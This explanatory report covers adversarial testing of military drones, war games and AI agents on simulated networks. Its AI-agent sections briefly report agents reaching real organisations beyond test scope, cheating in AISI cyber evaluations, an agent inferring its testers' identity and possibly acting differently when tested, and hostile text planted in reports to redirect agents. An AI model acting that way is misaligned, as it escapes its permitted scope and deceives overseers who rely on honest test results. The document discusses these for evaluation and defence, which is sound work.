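The researchers had advantages that a gun crew lacks. They could play a huge number of games against an exact copy of their opponent, and a computer simulates Go perfectly. An enemy with one captured drone and a few flights a week would learn much more slowly. But Pelrine's wins show that an attacker may need the researchers' advantages only to find a trick, not to use it.

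### Cameras and robot arms

Researchers who study image classifiers went through this cycle earlier. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences against altered images. Seven depended on hiding the information that standard attack software used to decide which pixels to change. After changing their method, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around all 13 of the newer defences they examined, although many had already been tested against attacks that were supposed to adapt to them. These studies mostly concern small changes to image files, so they are better evidence about how to test a defence than about what will happen on a battlefield.

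More recent work tests whole machines. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Ningfei Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published attacks against the sign recognition in commercially available cars. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions, but the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested. One likely reason is that many of these systems remember a sign after detecting it.

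Such a memory changes what the attacker has to do. Suppose a sticker hides a stop sign in 90% of camera frames, and each frame is independent of the others. The sticker will hide the sign in 20 consecutive frames only about 12% of the time, and a single clear frame may be enough for the car to remember the sign. But a fake sign may only have to fool the camera briefly. Testers who attack the classifier alone could therefore overestimate the threat from hidden signs and underestimate the threat from fake ones.

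In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2025), Taowen Wang, Han and colleagues studied robot arms controlled by models that turn a camera picture and a written instruction directly into movements. They placed a small coloured patch in the camera's view, with a pattern designed to disturb the arm's movements rather than change a label. In simulated tasks, success rates fell by up to 100%, though that worst result was not typical. The same goal would be useful for a red team attacking the strike drone. The team should get credit for causing a wrong turn or a wrong strike, but not for causing a wrong label that the rest of the software corrects.

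In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) argue that engineers have proved many useful methods in cars and factories, but that civilian developers never had to anticipate an enemy. Their institute, fortiss in Munich, wants adversarial testing to begin in 2026 and 2027, and trials under realistic operational conditions by 2030. This is a proposal from an institute that hopes to do some of the work, so it is weak evidence of how well the methods will transfer to defence.

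### Setting the rules for a red team

The US Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems supports adaptive testing in general terms. It recommends repeated rounds of attack, with testers changing their methods as they learn about the system, as well as simulated opponents with realistic AI and checks on each layer of defence. It acknowledges that assumptions about an enemy's behaviour may be wrong, that the people and equipment are expensive, and that repeated attacks wear out the system under test. But its section on the method gives no rule for how much the red team should know, how long it should have or when it may stop. Those choices can decide the result, so the planner should write them down before the attacks begin.

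The planner first defines what counts as a win for the opponent. Against the strike drone, a win might be any flight on which the drone attacks something other than a gun, or any three flights in a row on which it finds nothing. A vague goal such as "degrade performance" leads to arguments afterwards about whether the opponent met it.

The next choice is how much the red team knows about the drone. An outsider sees only what an enemy could see from the ground. A better-informed team gets a captured drone to experiment on, and the best-informed team gets the design documents and the software. The threat model should suggest which of these is realistic, but testing at two levels is useful. If outsiders find no weakness in four weeks and a team with the documents finds one in two days, the drone's security depends mainly on the enemy's ignorance, and could be lost once the enemy recovers an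 intact drone.

A red team's budget might be four people for 20 working days, £5,000 for materials and 30 flights. An enemy may have many more people and several months to prepare. Planners can't match that, but they can partly compensate by giving the red team knowledge that would take the enemy months to acquire.

The red team should be free to try anything within its budget that the law, safety and the threat model allow. An umpire rules on doubtful cases and records every refusal with the reason. Testers can often simulate the effect of an attack that would be unsafe to carry out. The umpire should usually allow an attack if the only objection is that it would disrupt the day's schedule.

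Within each round, the drone's software should stay the same while the red team changes its methods. In Alaska, both sides changed from day to day, which made failures hard to explain. The engineers can make repairs between rounds, but the red team then needs more time and flights to attack the repaired version, because repeating the old attack would test the repair only against that attack.

The test should continue after the team confirms a weakness. The umpire can ban that trick and send the team to look for another. The test ends when the budget runs out, or earlier if it meets a stopping rule that the planner set in advance, such as ten working days without a new kind of failure. A reader cannot weigh a finding of "no vulnerabilities" without knowing what the team had to work with, so the report should say, for example, that four people with the design documents found no way to steer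 the drone in 20 days.

Testers also need to repeat successful attacks, because the best result among many attempts is partly due to luck. Suppose the team tries 50 attacks in two simulated flights each, and every attack has a true success rate of 30%. On average, 9% of the attacks, or four or five of them, will succeed in both flights and appear to work every time. Running each of those another 20 times would show that they are no better than the rest.

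The records should include failed attempts, since a later team could otherwise spend a week repeating them. For each attempt, testers should record the software version, what the red team knew, what it expected to happen and what did happen. They should also record the hours and money the team spent before its first success, because a weakness found in an afternoon is more worrying than one that took a month to find.

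### The war game that started again

The best-known dispute over a red team's freedom concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, a US war game that cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people. Joint Forces Command ran it to try out new ways of fighting, using both live troops and simulated forces. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the forces of the enemy, an imaginary country in the Persian Gulf.

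Van Riper knew that the Americans would listen to his radios, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier. He attacked first, with massed missiles and small boats, and sank 16 American warships in the simulation. The organisers put the ships back and carried on. By Van Riper's account, they later made him expose some of his air defences and forbade him to fire on approaching transport aircraft. He gave up command of the enemy force partway through and complained that the outcome was scripted.

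General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the decision to restore the destroyed fleet. He argued that leaving it out would have meant nearly two weeks of doing nothing, while restoring it let everyone continue the experiment. Thousands of real troops had travelled to take part and were available only on particular days. Vice Admiral Marty Mayer of Joint Forces Command denied that anyone had fixed the results, and said the aim was to examine concepts, not to see who would win.

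Pace's argument justifies restarting the game, but not using the later American victory as evidence that the concepts would survive a clever enemy. William Kernan, the general in charge, had promised beforehand that the enemy could win. Joint Forces Command later conceded in its report that the organisers had constrained the enemy so much that the final outcome was scripted.

A planner in the same position can score the free-play part of the test up to the moment of defeat, close that record, and then restart as a separately labeled exercise. The troops still get their training, and nobody can later quote the exercise result without the test result.

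### Scripts, free play and automated search

Scripted trials are still useful because two products can face the same flight, which makes comparisons fair. In the Government of Canada's *Counter Unmanned Aerial Systems (CUAS) 2024 Test Plan Template*, companies that want to test equipment for stopping drones request the types and numbers of targets that a red team will fly, and an annex lists the available flight scenarios. This is a sensible way to share scarce range time, but a real enemy will choose its own drones and how to fly them.

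In free play, the red team decides what to do as it goes along. This is the best way to find surprises, but a bad way to rank systems. If one drone meets an inventive jamming crew on Monday and another meets the same crew on Friday, when it is exhausted, the difference in the drones' scores may be due entirely to the crew.

Automated search lets a computer choose the attacks, usually in simulation. It can try thousands of variations and repeat each one exactly. For the strike drone, a team might describe an attack with six numbers: when a false position begins, how large the error is, how quickly it grows, where a decoy stands, how much netting covers the real gun, and how long the radio link is down. The threat model sets the range for each number.

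The team then needs an objective, a score that measures how close an attack came to causing a failure. The distance between the farmhouse and the drone's aim point is a much better score than whether the drone struck the farmhouse. Nearly every run would score "no" on the second measure, which gives the computer no guidance on what to try next. With distance, if one attack brings the aim point to within 400 metres of the farmhouse and another to within 250, the computer can try variations of the second.

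The simulator runs the drone's software under each attack and returns the drone's distance from the farmhouse. Wind and camera noise vary from flight to flight, so the team runs each attack several times and uses the average distance, or the shortest if even one strike on the farmhouse would be intolerable.

An optimiser, the program that picks the next attacks, might begin with 200 random ones. It keeps the 20 with the shortest distances, runs slightly altered copies of them and repeats the process. An optimiser that needs fewer runs fits a statistical model to the results so far. It then tries attacks for which the model predicts a short distance, along with some for which the prediction is very uncertain, so that it doesn't spend the whole night refining one mediocre attack.

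Searching takes far less time than running every possible attack. With ten possible values for each of the six numbers, there are a million attacks. At 20 minutes per flight and 50 simulations at once, running each attack once would take about 278 days. A search that needs 3,000 runs would finish in 20 hours, though it might miss a failure that running every attack would have found.

Finally, testers rerun each failure with the same random numbers to confirm it, then remove one condition at a time to see which ones matter. If the drone still aims at the farmhouse when the radio link works, the link problem didn't cause the error. Testers also have to rule out faults in the simulator, since an optimiser will exploit a decoy that wrongly floats above the ground as readily as a real weakness in the drone. Only failures that survive these checks are worth testing in a real flight.

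The Department of Defense also recommends searching for boundaries, the places where a small change in conditions causes a large change in behaviour. If the simulated drone copes with a position error of 600 metres but fails at 650, the real flights should test errors between those values. In its guidebook, the department warns that this search requires sufficiently representative models.

The guidebook describes a related method, failure path testing, in which testers feed the software invalid inputs, interrupt its network or limit its memory to see whether it recovers. This can expose faults that an enemy could trigger without knowing anything about guns or decoys, though according to the guidebook the method can also raise false alarms and miss real problems.

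However long it runs, an automated search can find failures only among the attacks it can represent. No setting of those six numbers produces a Marine under a cardboard box. KataGo's adversary could try any legal move in Go, but war has no complete list of possible moves, so people have to supply new kinds of attack. Once somebody has thought of the box, engineers can add its size, colour and speed to the simulator, and the computer can search for the most deceptive combination.

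### Two drone trials in six months

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme is a $1.1 billion effort to buy more than 200,000 cheap attack drones, mostly after competitions called Gauntlets. It held two in 2026. Troops flew the drones in both, but only Gauntlet II is known to have included hired opponents with jammers.

Gauntlet I took place at Fort Benning in Georgia in February and March. Operators got two hours of training on each system, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*. Skycutter, a British company working with the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall, won with 99.3 points out of 100. Neros, whose radio did well in Alaska, came second with 87.5.

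Jamming is very unlikely to have counted towards those scores. Travis Metz, the programme's manager, said at a hearing on 5 March that operators scored how the drones performed on missions and whether they would take them to war (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026). He did not mention jamming when he described the scoring. The programme's website, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program*, lists strikes over long distances and in urban settings, and operators' opinions on matters such as ease of use, but not jamming.

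These official accounts don't explicitly rule it out. West and Metz (2026), in *The American Small Drone Industrial Base*, told senators that counter-drone measures would "increase" after the first phase, which could mean an increase from nothing or from a little. The plainest statement is in the trade press. Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions* reports that the long-distance targets, at up to 10 kilometres, were in a "non-jamming environment", but doesn't say the same about the urban mission.

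The winner may therefore have had an advantage that the test never measured. According to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026), operators can fly Skycutter's drone through a fibre-optic cable, which counters jamming and spoofing. Skycutter's 99.3 points are evidence of good flying and easy handling. The organisers called the ranking a "snapshot" of performance on particular missions, not a statement about the best drones in America.

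### What the organisers promised for Gauntlet II

The plans for Gauntlet II were much closer to an adaptive test. Lieutenant Colonel Leo Burkardt, who was responsible for its design, said soldiers would write dynamic, unscripted scenarios. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II* reports that performance under jamming was supposed to be a key factor even in the June qualifier. The same publication's *Gauntlet Phase II* predicted "continuous electronic warfare" against both control links and satellite navigation. Metz had told senators that the Pentagon's counter-drone task force would try to knock down all the drones.

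However, officials admitted at Burkardt's session that rules on radio signals made realistic jamming tests difficult, and they had no quick solution. In its June preview, *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*, the War Department promised night operations and confined settings but did not mention jamming.

The event took place at Fort Carson in Colorado in August and early September. ExecutiveGov reports that the drones faced electronic warfare and controlled live attacks by counter-drone systems in "separate lanes", parts of the trial each set aside for one kind of challenge. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the drones were also jammed during the main missions. If they weren't, those missions were easier than the plans had suggested.

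### Ukrainian companies play the enemy

Three companies supplied the electronic opposition, including the Ukrainian firms Phantom Defense and Unwave. Phantom Defense brought several jammers, a device for intercepting drones' video signals and a control system to coordinate them, according to the Ukrainian news outlet LB.ua. Unwave brought four jamming systems. This was a great improvement on the 20-year-old equipment in Alaska, since both companies make equipment for a war in which jamming and drones change constantly. But the trial was adaptive only if their crews studied the drones and changed their methods between flights, and neither company has said whether they did.

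Phantom Defense claims that its equipment suppressed drones at Gauntlet II. 24tv.ua's *Украинские силы РЭБ подавляли сигналы дронов на военной базе США* notes that the company did not publish how many drones it suppressed, which models they were or what share of attempts succeeded. Perennial Autonomy, which won the long-distance category, claims that its drones proved reliable under "heavily contested conditions", Military Times reports. Both companies have a commercial interest in their claims, but both claims can be true, because the jammers may have stopped other companies' drones.

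Nobody has publicly established whether the lanes counted in the ranking. According to ExecutiveGov, the judges weighed field performance, operators' feedback, and each company's manufacturing and supply chain. "Field performance" could include the lanes or only the main missions. Some companies also may not have faced the jammers. LB.ua counts 14 drone makers in the trials with the jamming companies, whereas Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, gives 19 companies for Gauntlet II as a whole. The outlets may have counted differently, but if five companies never faced the jammers, it would have been hard to use the lanes to rank all 19 fairly.

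### Why the ranking changed

The leaderboard changed a lot at Gauntlet II, which introduced separate rankings for long-distance strikes and close-quarters fighting. Skycutter fell to fourth in the long-distance ranking and missed the top five at close quarters. Neros came third at long distance and first at close quarters. Nine companies filled the ten places in the two top fives. Three of them had won orders at Gauntlet I, three had competed there without winning any, and the other three were not on its published list of entrants.

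It is tempting to conclude that jamming had exposed the weaker drones, but too much else had changed.

| | Gauntlet I | Gauntlet II |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Fort Benning, Georgia | Fort Carson, Colorado |
| Field | About 25 invited companies | 19 companies, after a qualifier with 49 |
| Longest strike | 10 kilometres | 15 kilometres |
| Night flying | Optional and unranked | Part of each run |
| Operators' training | Two hours | Four days, as planned |
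| Jamming | None in the long-distance mission | Separate lanes; effect on the ranking unclear |
| Ranking | One list | Two lists |

Any of these could change the order of the list. A heavier battery helps at 15 kilometres but is a burden indoors. Four days of training favours capable drones that are hard to master, while two hours would have penalised them. Fort Carson is about 1,700 metres higher than Fort Benning, and propellers produce less lift in thinner air. The companies had also spent five months improving their designs, and the Pentagon expected to stop buying drones with motors or batteries from China and some other countries. The same company might therefore have entered quite different hardware.

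Chance also affected the results of Gauntlet I. Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* describes the effects of the weather and of differences between operators.

Officials were proud that all 11 designs in the long-distance event at Gauntlet II reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24% of the drones at Gauntlet I had reached 10. This is probably real progress, but part of the increase comes from the qualifier, which removed many of the weaker designs before the event. The comparison may also be between designs and individual drones, and a design can count as reaching the distance if only one of its drones arrives.

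To isolate the effect of jamming, the organisers would need to test each drone with and without it, a comparison that was also missing in Alaska. Suppose drone A hits its target on 90% of flights without jamming and 45% with it, while drone B manages 80% and 72%. A is ten points better without jamming but 27 points worse with it. A single combined score or a ranking would hide this difference.

The Pentagon may already have most of the data needed to measure the effect of jamming. Its operators flew 1,858 sorties at Gauntlet II, and if the logs show when the jammers were on, analysts could compare each design's results with and without them. Buyers would learn more from even a published summary of that comparison than from the leaderboard. The organisers could also compare the results with those from Gauntlet III, due about six months later, if some of the same drones fly the same routes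 again.

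## Testing software agents on simulated networks

Gauntlet II's buyers would need to compare results with and without an opponent. That comparison is much easier when the system under test is only a program, because testers need no waiver from the aviation authorities and can copy a whole network, switch a defender on or off, and start each run from the same point.

Such a program is often an AI agent, a language model that receives a goal, chooses a command, reads the result and repeats these steps until it finishes or runs out of budget. Some agents attack networks, ideally so that the owners can fix the weaknesses before real attackers exploit them. Others defend networks or help military staff make plans. For the strike drone, an agent might guard the computers the crew use to prepare target lists and software updates.

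### What the network contains

A simulated network, or cyber range, is a group of computers that imitates an organisation's network. It might have web servers, databases and office machines, with barriers between sections and weaknesses that the builders added on purpose. An attacking agent typically starts with access to one part and tries to take over the rest. Testers count the machines it controls or the "flags" (short pieces of text hidden on the machines) it finds.

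Many ranges have no defenders. In a real company, an intruder who sets off an alarm may be locked out within minutes, but on an undefended range the alarm has no consequences.

Simulated networks also often lack ordinary users, which can bias a result either way. Real staff choose bad passwords and log in at odd hours, so an intruder has more to exploit and more activity to hide in. But they also complain when something stops working, which can expose the intruder. Real networks are also messier, with forgotten servers and undocumented exceptions that can help an attacker or break an attack that worked on a tidy copy. Evaluation in synthetic environments gives only a limited understanding of real-world use, according to the UK government's *When AI leaves the lab*.

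A range built to measure attacking skill is unlikely to contain text that an enemy has planted for the agent to read. This omission matters more for agents that defend or plan than for those that attack.

### A 32-step attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has a range called The Last Ones that simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over entirely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the initial break-in.

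Each run has a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A run with either of two Claude Opus models cost roughly $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. That is cheap compared with a day on a missile range, yet AISI's main results come from only ten runs per model.

| Model | Results published | Complete takeovers | Average steps out of 32 |
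|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 | |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | |

The first two rows come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and the last two from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The earlier GPT-5.5 result is from Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI's May post does not explain why the GPT-5.5 result rose from two to three, but a difference of one run means very little.

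Even the rise from three to six successes is weak evidence by itself. If both versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, nine successes would still split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. Results on a second range, Cooling Tower, make the improvement more credible. The newer version completed it in three of ten attempts, and no model had completed it before.

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The earlier version of the model failed there in April, but AISI pointed out that it had got stuck in the ordinary computing sections, so the failure was little evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial controls.

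AISI concluded from the April tests that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once it had access to the network. AISI could not be sure that the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because the test ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools and did not penalize the model for setting off alerts.

AISI said in May that it was adding active defences, but in July its ranges still lacked them. As of 25 November, AISI's blog listed no results from a defended range.

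Other features of the test may understate the danger. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit, so an attacker with a larger token budget might get further. It also had no human help. *BlueSTAR* (2026), which proposes an autonomous defending agent, cites an espionage campaign reported by Anthropic in which AI did 80–90% of the work and human operators stepped in at four to six decision points. Similar help may allow an agent that would otherwise have stopped at step 22 to complete the takeover.

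### What a defender changes

Suppose an agent takes over an undefended network in 60% of runs. Testers then add alarms that have a 5% chance of detecting it at each of 32 steps, and a defender who permanently removes it at the first detection. The agent's chance of getting through all 32 steps undetected is 0.95^32, or about 19%, so its success rate falls to about 12%.

However, this calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way when a defender is watching. An agent that loses nothing by setting off alarms has no reason to avoid them, whereas a more careful one might set off far fewer and take longer. Testers therefore can't correct an undefended result by multiplying it by an alarm rate, and have to run the test again with a defender.

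In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) used AI agents as both attackers and defenders. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked two simulated networks for an hour at a time, first unopposed and then against defending agents in different positions.

| Defence | Flags captured on 6 machines | Flags captured on 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent guarding one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30, depending on the machine and the defending model |
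| A separate agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Guarding a single machine helped little, because the attacker could go through another with the same weakness. Defending every machine stopped the attack completely, but on the larger network the defenders blocked connections so broadly that every server became unreachable. The published results cover flags, time and cost, but not whether legitimate users could still work.

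The paper's percentages are also misleading. When an agent guarded one of the databases on the larger network, the attacker captured 20 flags, the same number as without a defender. The defender therefore contributed nothing, but the table lists the defence's success rate as 33% because that figure counts the ten flags that the attacker never found in either case.

On two more complex commercial ranges, the defender started half an hour before the attacker and had a plan of the network and its administrative passwords. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took control of all 16 machines when there was no defender and none when there was one. In a company scenario, the defender slowed the attacker to a third of its speed and reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%. A smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster in the company scenario, so it would have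 ranked higher on detection time alone, but it lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence. It failed to change stolen passwords and locked itself out.

Most of the authors work for Alias Robotics, which apparently makes the smaller model, or for the company that supplied the commercial ranges. They have an interest in the results, so there is good reason to want an independent repeat of the tests, though their reporting of an unflattering result for the smaller model counts in their favour.

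*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on eight simulated networks with 156 internal machines. Some of the networks include security software, a monitoring operator who reacts to suspicious behaviour, or honeypots, which are decoys that reveal an intruder. Agents got past some defences but also triggered honeypots and left warning signs. The best system solved 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks. More concrete hints raised its score to 46.3%, which shows how much an attacker's knowledge matters. The 31.7% score is lower than in AISI's tests, but the gap doesn't measure the effect of defence because the tasks also differ.

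### An agent that nobody tries to deceive

Agents that defend or plan, by contrast, look safer than they are if nobody in the test tries to mislead them.

According to *BlueSTAR*, network defence software commonly raises alerts and carries out scripted responses, while people make the higher-level decisions. Handing those decisions to an agent removes the analyst who might have doubted an alert. An intruder can influence what the agent sees, and may want it to overlook an attack or overreact to a false one. If the strike drone's crew depend on a server that the agent will shut down at the first sign of trouble, the enemy may only have to create that sign on the morning of a mission to disrupt it. The people who stopped robotaxis with traffic cones exploited the same kind of safety response.

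In the tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the attacker tried to capture flags or machines. The results therefore provide little evidence about how the defenders would cope with an opponent whose main aim was to deceive them.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes an additional weakness of language models, which may treat a document as both information and instructions. An enemy who can get text into a report may therefore be able to change what the agent does next. Checking the report's format won't catch this, because a hostile sentence can be well formed.

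### Realism against isolation

A realistic network has connections to the outside world for software updates, web searches and email. Each connection makes the test more like real use but also gives the agent a way out of the test network. AISI and *BlueSTAR* report that agents reached real organisations in several 2026 evaluations.

Testers can tell an agent which systems are out of scope, as they did in an AISI evaluation that OpenAI describes. This makes it easier to judge afterwards whether the agent overstepped, but it can't stop the agent from doing so. The network itself has to block contact with systems outside the test.

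Internet access can also inflate an agent's score. In a training lab from the company Hack The Box, an agent run by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reached 19 of 27 flags, partly by finding published solutions online. The researchers accepted only 14 as legitimate. Cutting the connection would have prevented this, but it would also have kept the agent from reading manuals that are available to a real attacker.

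A copy of a real system is a useful compromise because it keeps much of the original's mess without putting the live service at risk. During a two-week exercise, AISI had several models look for configuration mistakes in a staging version of its own research platform, a copy used for trying out changes. The models found real problems, which the staff fixed. Such a copy still needs to be isolated, and its owners should replace any passwords that also work on the original.

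An isolated agent may still detect that it is being tested. In another experiment, an agent in an isolated environment worked out AISI's name and inferred the identity of a human operator, despite the institute's initial countermeasures. A model that recognises a test may act differently in it, so testers should check the records for signs of recognition. They should also check for cheating, which AISI found in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

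### Agents in a military headquarters

In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, which is meant to search intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The department promised rigorous testing, but what that should involve is far from settled, especially as the Pentagon's 2024 manual on testing AI excludes generative AI for now.

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices, mainly from American, British and NATO documents. They concluded that the public record can't support broad claims about how such agents will behave. Testers may be able to support narrower claims if they start with a bounded mission statement that sets out the agent's role, the conditions in which it may work and the limits on its use. Makers of driverless cars similarly specify the roads, weather and speeds a car is designed for. Testers can then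 sample scenarios from the mission statement and report how much of it they covered.

The researchers acknowledge that conditions in a war are harder to describe in advance than conditions on a road. The mission statement therefore needs to cover the opponent's behaviour as well as the agent's.

In one of the five scenarios, an agent maintains a shared picture of the ships and aircraft around a naval force. It combines radar, acoustic sensors and allied reports, and decides which source to consult next. A bounded mission statement might limit the agent to one strait, 12-hour watches, six named sources and up to 200 vessels, and require it to keep working after losing any two sources. The statement might also allow it to advise the officer on watch but not to send orders. Testers could then use the statement to design a calm watch, a crowded one, and a crowded one with two sources missing.

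Deception can enter each of these watches at several points. An allied report might describe a ship that does not exist, and a second report might seem to confirm it while relying on the same false source. Another report might include wording that makes the agent stop consulting a sensor. Testers can insert each of these reports directly and measure its effect on the picture and on the agent's advice.

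The test should also continue past the change of watch, because the agent in this scenario hands over its inferences and observations without separating them. A false report at 10:00 could therefore look like an established fact to the officer who takes over at noon.

Errors can also spread through a coalition. In another scenario, each country's agent sends summaries in ordinary language to a central agent. If one summary contains a false claim, testers can check whether the central agent attributes the claim to its source or presents it as the coalition's shared view.

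Even without deception, the same agent may give different advice in identical runs. Suppose it gives bad advice in 8% of honest runs and 12% of deceptive ones. Testers would need nearly 900 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. If deception raised the rate to 40%, about 25 of each would be enough. Simulation is therefore useful for finding small effects, and sessions with real officers can concentrate on the deceptions that cause large ones.

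With so many runs, testers may want another language model to judge the results. An enemy could exploit that model too. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, increased judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. They recommend validating these judges before using them, and using them to sort results, not to certify a system.

The proposals are reasonable but largely untested. The researchers ran no experiments, and classified programmes may already do some of what they recommend. They also did not study whether officers can supervise these agents effectively, leaving that for later work.

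### Questions to ask about a result

If a supplier claims that its agent stopped 95% of attacks on a simulated network, a buyer should first ask how many attacks there were and how many would have succeeded with no defender. The buyer should also ask whether the attacker could change its methods after a failure, what it knew at the start and whether it lost anything by setting off alarms.

The buyer should next ask whether the defending agent got a head start, or passwords and network plans that it would not have in use. Could ordinary users still work while it was defending? Did anyone plant false alerts or hostile text, and did the testers check the records for cheating? For a planning agent, the buyer should also ask to see the mission statement and find out which parts the scenarios left out.

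Finally, the buyer should ask how many runs ended because the test equipment failed. In the Hack The Box lab, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues lost eight of ten runs with an older attacking model to dropped connections and stalled tools. If the lab had included a defender and the testers had counted those runs as successful defences, the defender would have scored at least 80% without doing anything.

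## Judging readiness when some threats were not tested

A buyer who gets good answers to all of those questions still has test results for only some of the conditions the system will meet in use, and someone has to decide whether to use it anyway. Other people can check that decision if it is based on a calculation of how much of the mission the tests covered and how much the untested part could change the result.

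Suppose the strike drone hit its target on 19 of 20 test flights without jamming and on 15 of 20 against old jammers. Nobody has flown it against combined jamming and spoofing, in which the enemy cuts the drone's radio link and feeds it a false position, so the crew can't see that it is off course. The programme office reports a success rate of 85% (34 hits in 40 flights).

This pooled score depends on how the testers divided their flights among test conditions. If they flew another 60 missions without jamming and hit the target on 57 of them, the score would rise to 91%, even though the drone had not changed.

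### From test scores to mission success

A better estimate weights each result by how often the drone will meet that condition, like the earlier sum for failure rates:

mission success = sum of *p(c)* × *s(c)* over all conditions

Here *p(c)* is again how often condition *c* occurs, and *s(c)* is the drone's success rate when it does. Suppose the threat model predicts no jamming on 20% of missions, old jammers on 30%, and combined jamming and spoofing on 50%. If *x* is the unknown success rate under the combined attack, then:

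mission success = (0.2 × 0.95) + (0.3 × 0.75) + 0.5*x* = 0.415 + 0.5*x*

Since *x* could be anything from 0 to 1, mission success may lie anywhere from 41.5% to 91.5%. The 50-point gap equals the untested share, the part of the expected conditions of use that has no test evidence.

To reach 85% overall, the drone would have to succeed on 87% of missions under the combined attack, which is better than it did against old jammers alone. If the planner assumes that adding spoofing can't make a mission easier, *x* is at most 0.75 and the upper limit drops to 79%. That assumption is plausible but could be wrong, so the planner should state it. The software might cope better with a link that is lost permanently than with one that keeps cutting out and returning.

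*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applies the same sum to machine learning in general. It splits a model's accuracy into the part from situations with enough examples in the data and the part from "blind" situations with too few. A model can therefore do well on a standard test and still be unreliable in much of its actual use.

### Luck, and an enemy who chooses

With only 20 flights per condition, the observed hit rate can differ widely from the true rate by chance. For 19 hits in 20, a 95% confidence interval (a range from a method that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time) runs from 75% to almost 100%. For 15 hits in 20, it runs from 51% to 91%. Using both low ends in the sum gives a mission success of 30%, and using both high ends gives 97%.

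The shares are uncertain too. If the two tested conditions stay in the same proportion to each other, the drone's average success across them is 83%, and the lower limit before sampling error is:

lowest possible mission success = 0.83 × (1 − *u*)

where *u* is the untested share. With an untested share of 30%, the limit is 58%. With 70%, it is 25%. If the enemy can impose the untested condition on every mission, it is zero. An enemy who can choose freely among the three conditions will pick whichever is worst for the drone, so mission success could be zero and could not exceed the 75% that the drone managed against old jammers.

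A commander can reduce the untested share without more testing by restricting where the drone flies. On a stretch of front where only one mission in ten meets the combined attack, the range before sampling error narrows to 75–85%. The narrower range holds only until the enemy moves his spoofing unit, which he has good reason to do once the drones start doing damage.

Sending more drones at each gun may help less than it seems. If each drone has a 75% chance of hitting the gun and they fail independently, all three drones in a group will miss only 1.6% of the time. But Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same moment. If a trick that fools one drone fools them all, the chance that all three miss is closer to 25%.

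### Sixty flights without a failure

Suppose the drone flies 60 missions against old jammers and never strikes the wrong target. Its true rate of wrong strikes may still be above zero. If the rate were 5% per mission, the chance of 60 missions without a wrong strike would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or 4.6%, so the result is evidence against a rate that high.

Medical researchers face the same problem when no patient in a small study has a particular side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact upper limit as 1 − α^(1/*n*), where *n* is the number of trials and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. For 60 trials, the limit is 4.9%. Dividing three by the number of trials, an approximation called the rule of three, gives 5%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 flights without a wrong strike.

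A record with no failures is weak evidence if the testers didn't look hard for them. For medical trials, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the drone's testers recorded an explosion near the right coordinates but never inspected the wreckage, some of the 60 flights they counted as clean may have hit a decoy or a tractor. Sixty flights over the same field on one afternoon are also weaker evidence than the formula suggests, because they aren't independent.

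The limit applies only to the conditions of the 60 flights. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety analysts can calculate it separately for subgroups such as age bands. If 30 of the drone's flights were at night, those flights alone show only that the rate at night is below about 10%. The drone never flew under the combined attack, so the rate there could be as high as 100%.

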